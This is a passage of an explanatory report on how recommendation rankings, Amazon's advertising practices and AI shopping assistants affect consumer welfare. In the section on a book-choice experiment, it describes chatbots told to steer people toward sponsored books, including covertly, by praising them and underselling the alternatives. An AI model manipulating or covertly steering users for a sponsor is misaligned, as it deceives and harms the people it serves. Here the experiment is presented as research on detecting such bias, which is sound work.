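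These differences are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than you might expect from the number of households, because people rented only 2,238 films from the menu during the whole experiment. The researchers could detect a difference when they counted the first slot or the first two as prominent, but not when they also counted the third.

#### Where the company and its customers disagree

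Zhang and colleagues use a model with two films to show how a company's interests can conflict with its customers'. One film costs the company more to supply than the other, and only one can have the prominent slot, where people are less sensitive to price and the company can charge a larger markup. Promoting a film raises profit most if its cost is at a certain level, and raises consumer surplus most if its cost is at a lower level. When both films' costs fall between those two levels, the company prefers to promote the film that costs more to supply, but customers would be better off if it promoted the other. The range of costs that creates this conflict widens as the difference in price sensitivity between the slots grows, and there is no conflict if people are equally sensitive to price in both.

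The researchers then used their estimates to simulate rankings that the company had not tried. They took 1,000 random sets of 15 films and found the best order for each of three goals: profit, consumer surplus, and total welfare (the sum of the two).

On average, the profit ranking gave buyers 8.4% less surplus than the ranking designed for them, and in the worst set it gave them 28.7% less. It also left them worse off than the ranking that maximised total welfare, and reduced total welfare by 2.1%. Using the ranking designed for buyers would have cost the company 7.2% of its profit, so it had an incentive to rank by profit instead.

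But the profit ranking gave buyers at least as much surplus as several commonly used systems: lists of the films with the most rentals, the most ratings or the highest ratings, and a recommender that promoted each customer's preferred genre. If a service switched from a bestseller list to a profit ranking, its customers would probably be no worse off, and Zhang and colleagues think they would be unlikely to notice.

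Restricting the selection to highly rated films, as a company might do to protect its reputation, narrowed the gap between the profit ranking and the best ranking for buyers by about two percentage points. It also reduced the total surplus, because there were fewer films to choose from.

The size of these losses depends heavily on the model. Each film had only two prices in the experiment, so the researchers had to extrapolate how much more some people would have paid. In their two-film model, they also assumed that a 1% price rise reduces sales by more than 1%, but the measured reductions were all smaller. They reran the comparison with the common lists for a range of price sensitivities, letting the company choose its prices as well, and the profit ranking still gave buyers at least as much surplus as the lists did. The comparison with the lists is therefore more convincing than the exact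 figure of 8.4%. The researchers did not test the more elaborate personalised recommenders that large shops use.

### Which demand shows the true value

Zhang and colleagues' figures, like the other surplus estimates, measure what a film is worth to people by what they will pay for it. But if people will pay more for a film when it is moved to the left, they may be overpaying for it there or undervaluing it on the right.

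In a simple example, a product costs nothing to supply. At a price of p dollars, 100 − 2p people buy it in an ordinary slot and 100 − p people buy it in a prominent slot. The seller's profit in the ordinary slot is p × (100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $25. In the prominent slot it is p × (100 − p), which is highest at $50. At these prices, 50 people buy in either case, and we can assume they are the same 50.

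If demand in the prominent slot reflects the product's true value, it is worth between $50 and $100 to these buyers, or $75 on average. By paying $50, they gain an average of $25 each, or $1,250 in total. If demand in the ordinary slot reflects the true value, the product is worth between $25 and $50 to the same buyers, or $37.50 on average. They then lose an average of $12.50 each by paying $50, or $625 in total.

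| | Ordinary slot, price $25 | Prominent slot, price $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 50 | 50 |
| Seller's profit | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Buyers' surplus if prominent-slot demand shows true value | +$2,500 | +$1,250 |
| Buyers' surplus if ordinary-slot demand shows true value | +$625 | −$625 |

On either assumption, moving the product to the prominent slot costs buyers $1,250, because the same 50 people buy it and each pays $25 more. But an economist who valued the product using the demand in each slot would conclude that the move doubled buyers' surplus from $625 to $1,250.

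Most of the harm in this example comes from the higher price. If the seller had to keep charging $25, it would sell 75 units in the prominent slot. If we value the product as buyers do in the ordinary slot, the extra 25 buyers would lose about $156 in total, and the original 50 would be no worse off. Prominence is therefore more dangerous to buyers when sellers can raise prices in response.

Either assumption could be right for a real product. A prominent slot might lead someone to read a film's description and realise how much she would enjoy it, in which case the higher value is better informed. Or she might wrongly take the film's position as a sign of quality, when the order in this experiment was random.

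The difference in price sensitivity came from the first four months of the experiment and faded afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think customers learned to tell good films from bad ones in the prominent slots, which would mean that some had been overpaying at first. The novelty of the menu may also have worn off. Premium subscribers could "like" films, and a film's slot had no detectable effect on its likes per rental. The researchers take this as evidence that the slots did not change people's tastes. There is also no sign in the likes that people enjoyed films less when they had rented them from a prominent slot, but with so few rentals a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

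If customers do learn, the company's extra profit from steering should shrink over time, but Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why it might not disappear. New customers keep arriving and have to learn for themselves. People also find it hard to tell when a slightly better film was available. And because looking further down the list takes effort, they may choose the prominent film even if they know it is second best.

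### "Defects" in Amazon's search results

Amazon earned almost $69 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has brought two cases about this business. The accusations differ, and Amazon has answered them separately.

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 and published a less redacted version of their *Complaint* (2023) that November. They allege that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements that made relevant products harder to find and steered shoppers towards more expensive ones. Amazon's staff allegedly called advertisements with little or no relevance to a search "defects". Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, allegedly told executives to accept more defects because advertising was so profitable.

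Vice reported two of the examples, which the FTC attributes to an Amazon executive. A search for a Seattle Seahawks T-shirt returned an advertisement for a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt, and a search for water bottles returned one for buck urine.

Ivanova (2023) reports in *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos’s urging* that the FTC also alleges that advertising brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. This is the same trade-off as with the two kettles. Senior executives allegedly gave guidance not to let concerns such as search relevance constrain advertising. According to the FTC, the number of advertisements on a single mobile search rose fivefold in a year.

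Amazon disputes this account. In a statement that GeekWire published in 2023, the company called the claim about Bezos's instructions "grossly misleading and taken out of context". It said its results mix sponsored and unsponsored products based on factors including relevance, reviews, price and delivery speed, and that customers' feedback was consistently positive. It also cited research in which the data company Kantar found Amazon's advertising to be the most useful and relevant to customers worldwide.

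The internal remarks would be strong evidence of steering if they mean what the FTC alleges, but the FTC selected them and Amazon disputes their context. No court has found that the advertisements harmed shoppers. Kantar's finding doesn't show that they were harmless, because Amazon's advertisements could be better than other companies' and still be worse than the unsponsored results they displaced.

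#### Hidden offers and the 2027 trial

In the 2023 case, the FTC mainly argues that Amazon illegally maintains monopolies, partly by punishing sellers who charge less on other sites. Advertising is a smaller part of the case. The FTC argues that Amazon was able to make its search results worse because shoppers and sellers had too few alternatives.

The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers it finds charging less on other sites by steering buyers away from their offers. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one offer for the "Buy Box", the panel with the buttons for adding the product to the basket or buying it at once. Nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through this panel, according to the FTC. It alleges that Amazon removes the lower-charging sellers' offers from the panel and may also bury their products in search results. Sellers then have a reason to raise their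 prices on other sites, which would make even shoppers who never use Amazon pay more.

Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the FTC and the states estimate Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. The estimate comes from one side in the case and does not measure the harm from irrelevant advertisements.

The court has dismissed some of the states' claims and will consider liability and remedies separately, according to Tech Policy Press. According to Rhodes, the trial is set for 29 March 2027, before a judge without a jury, and the last replies to pretrial motions are due on 23 December 2026. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported in October that the date was in dispute because another Amazon trial in California might be delayed.

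### The newer case about advertising prices

On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time over what it charges advertisers. They allege that Amazon told sellers it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder, but secretly charged winners more.

Suppose two equally relevant products compete for a slot, and their sellers bid $3 and $2 per click. In a second-price auction, the first seller wins and pays $2.01. But since 2019 Amazon has used what it calls a "soft reserve price", its own estimate of what the slot is worth. If that estimate is $2.60, the first seller pays $2.60. If it is $3.20, she still gets the slot and pays her full $3 bid. The FTC alleges that by 2024 advertisers were paying their full bid about 80% of the time, up from 30–40% in 2021, and that the scheme has probably cost them tens of billions of dollars.

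In its long 2026 statement on sponsored advertisements, Amazon responds to this newer case but does not address the alleged instruction to accept more "defects". Amazon argues that it described its auctions properly, that advertisers never pay more than they bid, and that they base their bids on results rather than on descriptions of the auction. It says the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

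Amazon also says that average winning bids fell by 50% over much the same period, because it gave more weight to relevance and less to bid size. If bids halved while the cost of a click stayed flat, advertisers must have paid a larger share of what they bid. This fits the FTC's figures on how often advertisers paid their full bid, but it doesn't show that Amazon deceived anyone.

The two sides also disagree about whether shoppers paid more. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that sellers had largely passed the higher costs on to consumers. Amazon replies that the FTC cites no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the FTC's own calculation of damages assumes sellers passed nothing on. Sellers could plausibly pass on some of the cost. If a seller pays for ten clicks to make one sale, an extra 20 cents per click adds $2 to the seller's cost. How much of the $2 is passed on depends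 on competition, which neither side's public figures measure.

Part of Amazon's statement addresses whether its advertisements are useful. The company says advertising helps new products that would otherwise appear below older ones with more reviews, and gives the example of advertisements for portable chargers shown to people searching for phone cables. It also says that about 92% of the Sponsored Products advertisements it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that its emphasis on relevance makes shoppers 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider clicking on or buying.

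That 58% comes from comparing Amazon's system with one that ranks advertisements by bid alone. Measuring the effect on shoppers would require comparing the advertisement with the unsponsored product that would have had the slot. Relevance here also largely means the predicted chance that a shopper will respond to the advertisement, so it has the same weakness as any other score based on clicks and purchases.

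The newer case has no findings yet. The FTC and the states disclosed more of their allegations in November, including that Amazon secretly raised advertising prices by as much as 250% (Law360, *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*).

### Targeted advertisements compared with search results

Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, studied a different kind of advertising, in which companies use data about people's behaviour to target ads at them across the web. In two online experiments, participants evaluated products from ads they had been shown, competing products that the researchers found through online searches, and products picked at random.

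The advertised products suited people better than the random ones, so in that sense the targeting seems to have worked. But they were more likely than the search results to come from low-quality sellers, and when the same product appeared in both, the advertised version tended to cost more. As with the films, how good targeted advertising looks depends on whether it is compared with random products or with what people could have found with a little effort.

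An advertisement can still help someone who would never have thought of searching for the product. If it introduces her to a $50 lamp that she values at $65, she gains $15 even if another shop sells it for $45. She would gain $20 if she searched for the lamp before buying it, so the harm depends on how often people buy without searching. The experiments compared offers and did not follow purchases, so they don't show how many people overpaid or what they thought of the products later. They also don't show that targeting caused the higher prices, which might instead reflect the cost of advertising or the kind of seller that relies on it.

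### Other objectives and the Digital Markets Act

Platforms may want more from their recommendations than commissions and advertising fees. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses independent advice as a benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform away from it. Some bring in money at once, such as promoting the platform's own products or creating more room for advertisements. Others benefit the platform later, such as keeping a customer coming back or making her more dependent on its other services. The list also includes public welfare and safety, so a platform that departs from independent advice isn't necessarily exploiting anyone.

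Their term "recommendation power" describes a platform that influences what people choose and controls whether sellers can reach them. A seller who gets most of its customers from a marketplace can't easily leave when its products drop in the rankings. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites earlier theoretical work showing that recommendations affect how sellers behave, which gives platforms an opportunity to bias results in their own favour. For example, a marketplace could make its unsponsored results worse so that sellers have to pay for advertisements. Franck and Peitz list this among the ways a platform could exploit its position, and the FTC alleges something similar about Amazon.

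Rankings alone rarely prove a profit motive, since a marketplace may put its own kettle first because that kettle is more profitable or because it arrives sooner. Even if the motive is clear, the estimated effect on buyers depends on what one assumes would happen under a different ranking. Franck and Peitz distinguish between holding everything else in the market fixed and letting sellers change their prices or leave. The two approaches can give opposite answers about whether buyers gain, as they did in Kaye's simulation of hotel recommendations.

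The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes rules in advance, so regulators don't have to prove harm in each case. It applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". The Italian research institute IAI says there are seven, including Amazon and Booking, and that the Commission found the law "fit for purpose" in its first review in April 2026.

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits gatekeepers from favouring their own products and services in rankings. Other provisions cover the use of data and require some transparency. Article 13 is meant to stop gatekeepers from evading their obligations, including through the design of their recommendations. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act protects certain choices for users and certain access rights for businesses, but does not regulate recommendation power as such.

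The Act therefore constrains some kinds of steering much more directly than others. If Amazon ranked its own lamp above a similar one from another company because its own was more profitable, the ban on self-preferencing would apply. If both lamps came from other companies and one seller paid a higher commission, the ban would not obviously apply. Article 6(5) also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which might cover some of these cases. But a marketplace could apply the same commission-based formula to every seller, treat its own products no better, and still rank the lamp with the higher commission first.

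## AI shopping assistants and conversational persuasion

A shopper looking at a page of search results can skip the sponsored kettle and read about the next one. If she asks a chatbot which kettle to buy, a single language model interprets her question, picks a few kettles and writes the descriptions she reads. It can also tailor those descriptions to her, for example by emphasising that a sponsored kettle is compact if she has mentioned a small kitchen. Sponsorship can then influence the advice itself, leaving no separate advertisement for her to skip.

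A chatbot's conversational abilities could also help buyers. Many people find it easier to explain what they need in conversation than in a search box, and a chatbot could warn them about a misleading claim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

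An AI shopping assistant suggests products and leaves the choice to the shopper, while an agent picks the product itself, usually asking her to approve the purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes examples of both at Amazon. Amazon's assistant Rufus answers questions and suggests alternatives, while the newer Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket and make routine purchases. An assistant that favours a sponsor still has to persuade the shopper, but an agent that did so would not, because she would see only the product it had picked.

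### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi and colleagues measured how well chatbots can talk people round. They recruited 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

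A fifth of the books that each person saw were "sponsored". The researchers picked these at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the others. Some people used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with one of five models that were current at the start of 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. There were five conditions:

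- Search placement: sponsored books took the first two of the ten places on each page, without a label.
- Chat placement: the chatbot showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
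- Hidden persuasion: the researchers instructed the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
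| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If sponsorship had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book. Placement alone had little effect, and the small difference between search and chat could easily be chance. Instructing the models to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over chat placement alone, so it changed the choice of at least one person in three. The five models did not differ significantly.

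Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so the persuasion changed which book people chose. The 61.2% figure does not measure how many extra books a shop would sell.

The comparison with search is also less dramatic than it looks, because a 22.4% share is barely above chance, so search placement hardly worked here. Real search advertisements might do better, since sellers usually pay to promote products that suit the search. But a real chatbot could also promote books that suited the reader instead of random ones, and Salvi and colleagues expect that this would make it more persuasive.

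### Praising one book and underselling the rest

To find out how the models did it, the researchers listed eleven techniques and had three newer models check every book description for each one. They counted a technique only when all three models agreed, and the results closely matched those of human readers.

When simply told to persuade, the models used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. They tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than the others, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They rarely made outright false claims.

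The assistants also described unsponsored books less favourably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books than of sponsored ones, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. These two techniques predicted people's choices best. When only the unsponsored books came with warnings, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when the assistant treated the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste.

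Those figures are only associations, because the models' techniques could depend on how each conversation went. For example, a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted a different description. Praise was also so common that the analysis could hardly have detected its effect.

Still, the pattern would make it hard to police a chatbot by checking its claims. The chatbot could say truthfully that an unsponsored novel starts slowly, yet mislead the reader by not mentioning that the sponsored novel does too.

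### Labels and concealment

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the warning and labels would reduce persuasion. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels may have helped somewhat or the difference could be chance. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison. Even with the labels, far more people chose sponsored books than with placement alone.

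A reader can learn from a label that somebody has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot has written three sentences about that book and half a sentence about a better one. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which turned the label to the sponsor's advantage.

One test for manipulation, proposed in an earlier section, is whether the influence would still work if the shopper knew how it worked. The labelled condition falls just short of this test because people knew which books were being promoted but not how. A fairer test would also tell them that the chatbot was underselling the other books.

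When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book. That is 20.7 points above the 20% baseline, about half the increase seen without concealment. The models made fewer personal appeals, and the gap in flat descriptions between unsponsored and sponsored books shrank from 42 points to 8, but they still wrote an average of 29 more words about the sponsored ones. People were also less likely to notice bias. Only 14.6% reported any, which is not reliably more than in the two placement conditions.

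The researchers also combined noticing bias and identifying sponsored books into one score. People who reported no bias scored zero, and everyone else scored the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. The average was 17.9% under persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealment, compared with about 3% for placement. Scores were low mostly because people didn't notice the bias. Among those who noticed the plain persuasion, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

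Even with the labels on the screen, 60% of people reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that promotion they had been warned about was not bias.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

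Of the 404 people in the persuasion condition, 152 initially kept the book and 252 took the dollar. After they learned about the sponsors, 26 of the 152 switched to the dollar and 5 people switched the other way. So 83% of those who had kept the book chose it again, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created "genuine conviction". But most people in the group had preferred a dollar to their book even before the disclosure.

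There are several reasons why a keeper might not change her mind:

- The book may have been a good one. Sponsored books were random picks from those that matched her request.
- The disclosure told her which books the chatbot had promoted, but not which of its claims were exaggerated. If it had convinced her that a thriller was perfect for her, she had no new information about the thriller.
- She could swap the book only for a dollar. If she now wished she had picked a different book, she had no way to show it.
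- She may not have chosen a sponsored book at all. About 39% of the group hadn't, and the disclosure gave them little reason to reconsider.

The last point means the 83% probably makes the sponsored books look better than they were. If people with sponsored books were as likely as the others to keep them the first time, about 93 of the 152 keepers had a sponsored book. If all 26 people who switched were among those 93, 28% of the 93 changed their minds.

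A reader can also keep the book and still be worse off for having been persuaded to choose it. Suppose the sponsored book is worth $3 to her and the one she would otherwise have chosen is worth $5. She keeps the sponsored book both times because it is worth more to her than $1 in cash, but she is still $2 worse off. Keeping the book also doesn't show that it would have been worth buying at full price. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2, so few participants can have valued their book at close to $7.40.

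Giving up the book isn't good evidence of harm either. The disclosure described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, so some people may have taken the dollar out of annoyance. On balance, about 5% of the group gave up the book in each of the three persuasion conditions, including the one with warnings and labels. The figure was 3% with neutral chat placement and 1% with search, which could be chance.

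People were as satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted sponsored books as when it was neutral. They rated the experience 4.16 out of 5 in both the plain persuasion and neutral chat placement conditions, compared with 3.85 for the search page. Their confidence that the book suited them was about the same in every condition. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore not have detected the chatbot's bias.

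The experiment used cheap books, and nobody spent their own money. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, a precaution people would probably take before buying a laptop. Each person made only one choice, so we don't know whether repeated use would make shoppers more trusting or more suspicious. Most importantly, the models promoted sponsors because the researchers told them to. The results are strong evidence that a shop could do the same with an ordinary model and a few lines of instructions, but they don't show how many shops do.

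### A correct ranking and a worse choice

An assistant with no sponsor can also leave a shopper worse off. In Guo and colleagues' model, three companies sell versions of a product: A is the best, B is in the middle and C is basic. A shop carries two of them, and without AI its customers compare only those two. An AI assistant can also find the third on another site. It has exact information on how much each buyer values each version, and it shows her the two that would leave her with the most consumer surplus.

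The buyer then makes a mistake that comes from salience. When she compares two products, she gives full weight to whichever differs more in proportion, price or quality, and too little weight to the other. At the prices sellers end up charging in the model, price always stands out more. She therefore picks the product with the highest

choice score = δ × worth to her − price

where δ is the weight she gives to quality, from 0.5 to 1. Here is an invented case with a δ of 0.5.

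| | Worth to her | Price | Consumer surplus | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine A | $200 | $90 | $110 | 10 |
| Coffee machine B | $170 | $70 | $100 | 15 |
| Coffee machine C | $80 | $35 | $45 | 5 |

The shop carries A and C. Without the assistant, the buyer compares those two and buys A, which gives her a surplus of $110. The assistant finds B on another site, correctly ranks A first and B second, and shows her both. She now buys B, and her surplus falls to $100.

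Machine A costs $55 more than C and is worth $120 more. She counts only $60 of that extra value, but this still exceeds the extra price, so she prefers A to C. A costs $20 more than B and is worth $30 more, but she counts only $15 of that, so she prefers B. Even if competition from B pushed the price of A down to $88, she would still choose B. A, the best machine, would then be cheaper and at the top of her list, but she would still be $10 worse off than without the assistant. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox.

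The assistant could avoid the problem by showing her A alone, or A with C. It would have to choose which products to show based on what she would buy from among them, as in the rule that Anwar and colleagues proposed for tempting recommendations. Guo and colleagues leave such an assistant for future work.

Few buyers may lose this way. Guo and colleagues check one case, in which the shop carries A and C, and find that less than 1% of buyers do. When the shop carries those two, the assistant always raises total consumer surplus, because the new competitor lowers prices and gives people another option.

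### When an agent chooses

An agent doesn't undervalue quality as the buyer does, so at the prices in the coffee machine example it would buy A for her. But once agents give quality its full weight, sellers can respond by charging a higher premium for it than they can while buyers undervalue it.

The next table applies Guo and colleagues' price formulas to a shop that carries A and B, with δ again at 0.5. The three products cost nothing to supply, so they could be photo-editing programs. One buyer values A at $660 and B at $528. The last two columns are averages over everyone in the market, including people who buy nothing.

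| | Price of A | Price of B | She gets | Her surplus | Average surplus | Average spent on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $105 | $42 | A | $555 | $735 | $79 |
| Assistant | $100 | $32 | B | $496 | $740 | $70 |
| Agent | $200 | $64 | B | $464 | $670 | $139 |

A is worth $132 more than B to this buyer, but when she compares them herself she counts only $66 of the difference. Without AI, A costs $63 more than B, so she buys A. The assistant brings in competition from C, and the price of B falls further than the price of A. A now costs $68 more than B, so she switches to B and loses $59 of surplus. In this case, about 5% of people lose by switching to a lower-quality program, though the average person gains $5.

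With the agent, A costs $136 more than B but is worth only $132 more to her, so the agent is right to pick B. She is still $91 worse off than without AI. Prices are twice as high with the agent as with the assistant because buyers who compare products themselves count only half the value of quality, while the agent counts all of it. Half is the lowest possible weight in the model, so the difference between agent and assistant prices would usually be smaller.

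The shop takes a fixed percentage of what people spend on A and B. Compared with having no AI, it therefore earns 77% more with the agent and 12% less with the assistant. In this case the shop would want to offer the agent, but its customers as a group would be better off with the assistant.

If the shop carries A and C instead, an agent can benefit both the shop and its customers. An assistant can also lead sellers to raise prices. The seller of B charges everyone the same, so a price cut to win budget buyers from C would also reduce what it earns from people choosing between A and B. If it gives up on the budget buyers, it can charge more, and so can the seller of A. In every case that Guo and colleagues can compare, the shop earns at least as much with an agent as with an assistant.

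This theory has not been tested with data on real shoppers, and it assumes that the AI knows people's tastes perfectly, that everybody uses it, and that sellers adjust their prices fully. If only a few shoppers used agents, sellers would have little reason to raise prices, and those shoppers would probably keep the benefit of better choices. Higher prices become a danger when agents do much of the buying.

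### Whether assistants raise sales

Amazon's investment in shopping assistants suggests that it expects them to make money. Guo and colleagues report that its Shop Direct programme now covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me feature can order tens of millions of them. They also cite research by Chenshuo Sun and others in which voice shopping assistants increased people's spending. In a large field experiment by Shuang Zheng and others, AI-enhanced search raised purchases by turning people's needs into better search terms.

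A company's own comparison between customers who use its assistant and customers who don't would be much weaker evidence, because people with a purchase in mind are more likely to ask for help. Many of the purchases the company credited to its assistant might have happened anyway, as with the 35% of Amazon's sales.

Salvi and colleagues assigned people at random and had predicted that chatbot users would be more likely to keep their book than search users. They found no reliable difference, but the margin of error is wide, and keeping a free book is very different from deciding to buy one.

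### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives chatbot companies a reason to favour some products even if they run no shop. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testowanie reklam w ChatGPT* (2026), the Polish page for its announcement, OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company says it labels them as sponsored, separates them visually from the answer, keeps them away from topics such as health and politics, and doesn't give advertisers access to people's chats.

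ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers to date. In early December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure assumes that revenue from a busy shopping period continues all year. Revenue growth also doesn't show that the advertisements sell much. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that some advertising agencies had complained in August of not seeing results.

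OpenAI chooses advertisements using the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, past chats and past responses to advertisements. Somebody asking about recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. In February the company said it would show the most relevant advertisement first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October a custom language model was used to infer what people wanted over several turns of conversation, and that the system was running auctions. The promise of independence covers the answer, but the choice of advertisement has the same problems as any other sponsored slot, except that the system has much more information about what the person is trying to decide.

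If OpenAI keeps its promise, the 61.2% result does not apply to ChatGPT, because the model that writes the answer has no sponsor to promote. The arrangement is closer to the book experiment's chat placement, which had little effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, and OpenAI's policy is in effect a voluntary version of this. They also cite a news report that Google has put advertisements in its AI-written search summaries since 2024.

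Users can't easily check such a promise. In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This suggests that the advertisements annoy few people, but it is poor evidence that the answers are unbiased, since people in the book experiment were as happy with a biased chatbot as with a neutral one.

An outside audit could test the promise more directly. Auditors would put the same few hundred shopping questions to ChatGPT every week and record which brands it mentioned, how warmly it described each one and any warnings it gave. They would then check whether its treatment of a brand changed after the brand started advertising, relative to similar brands that never advertised. They would need the descriptions as well as the mentions, because the bias in the book experiment lay largely in how the models described the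 alternatives. Auditors with access to the company's instructions to the model could also check whether they mentioned a sponsor, though a bias picked up in training would not appear in the instructions.

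## What the induced purchases cost after the sale

A shop's record of a purchase usually ends with the payment, or with a refund if the buyer sends the product back, but the purchase can affect the buyer for longer. She may pay interest on a lamp, spend her lunch hour returning it, or leave it unused in a cupboard. Making, delivering and disposing of the lamp also causes emissions and waste, which affect other people.

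Most figures on these costs cover online shopping in general, whether or not a recommender influenced the purchase. Wayfair's experiment, in which buyers returned slightly fewer of the products personalised to them, is an exception.

### Money and credit

Someone who spends $40 on a lamp can't spend it on anything else. Consumer surplus already deducts the price, so adding the $40 as a separate cost would count it twice. But deducting $40 assumes that the money would otherwise have bought something worth $40. To someone who will be short of rent at the end of the month, that $40 is worth much more. The same lamp at the same price can therefore be a gain for one buyer and a loss for another.

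Borrowing adds to the cost of a purchase. Suppose a buyer values the $40 lamp at $45, buys it with a credit card that charges 2% a month, and pays off the balance in twelve equal monthly instalments. The interest comes to $5.39, slightly more than the $5 she would have gained by paying cash.

Many shops also offer instalment plans at the checkout, commonly four payments over six weeks with no interest for people who pay on time. These plans can help a buyer who needs the lamp before payday, but they can hurt her if she focuses more on the first $10 than on the full $40 when deciding, or if she loses track of several plans at once. A $7 late fee would more than cancel her $5 gain.

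The shop has little reason to notice any of this, because the lender typically pays it soon after the sale and then collects from the buyer. A purchase that leads to missed payments looks the same in a log of orders as one the buyer could easily afford.

### Returns

American retailers expected customers to return 19.3% of online sales and 15.8% of all sales, or $849.9 billion, in 2025, according to the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The federation is the retailers' trade association, and Happy Returns is a company that handles returns. The title of the federation's *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025) indicates that the dollar figure is the value of the goods, not the cost of sending them back.

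A returned parcel costs a business €12.50 to €19.50 on average, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Fewer Returns Through Better Choices* (2026). This gives shops a stronger reason to avoid disappointing people than the example of products A and B suggested. If nobody returns A, and each return of B costs the shop its profit on the sale plus $18 in handling (about the middle of the Dutch range), A becomes more profitable than B after 31 returns instead of 77. That is 19% of B's buyers, close to the average return rate for online sales.

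This only works if buyers return things. In the survey by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, 82% of shoppers thought an online return should take 10 minutes or less, but that figure doesn't measure how long returns take. For a buyer who values her time at $18 an hour, a 10-minute return costs $3 and a 20-minute return costs $6. Product B is worth $35 to its buyers, so she gains $5, before counting her time, by getting her $40 back. She would return it if that took 10 minutes but keep it if it took 20.

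A fee has the same effect. In the survey, 72% of retailers had started charging in the previous year for at least one way of returning goods. When retailers described the effects of such fees, 53% reported a lower return rate. Some customers may have chosen more carefully because of the fee, but others probably kept things they didn't want.

Free returns also cost buyers something. If customers return 19.3% of sales and each return costs $18 to handle, the cost averages about $3.50 per sale, and shops presumably recover much of it through higher prices. People who seldom return things then pay for those who often do. People aged 18 to 30 reported returning 7.7 of their 30.4 online purchases in the past year, or about a quarter, while baby boomers reported returning 4.8 of 32.6, or about 15%.

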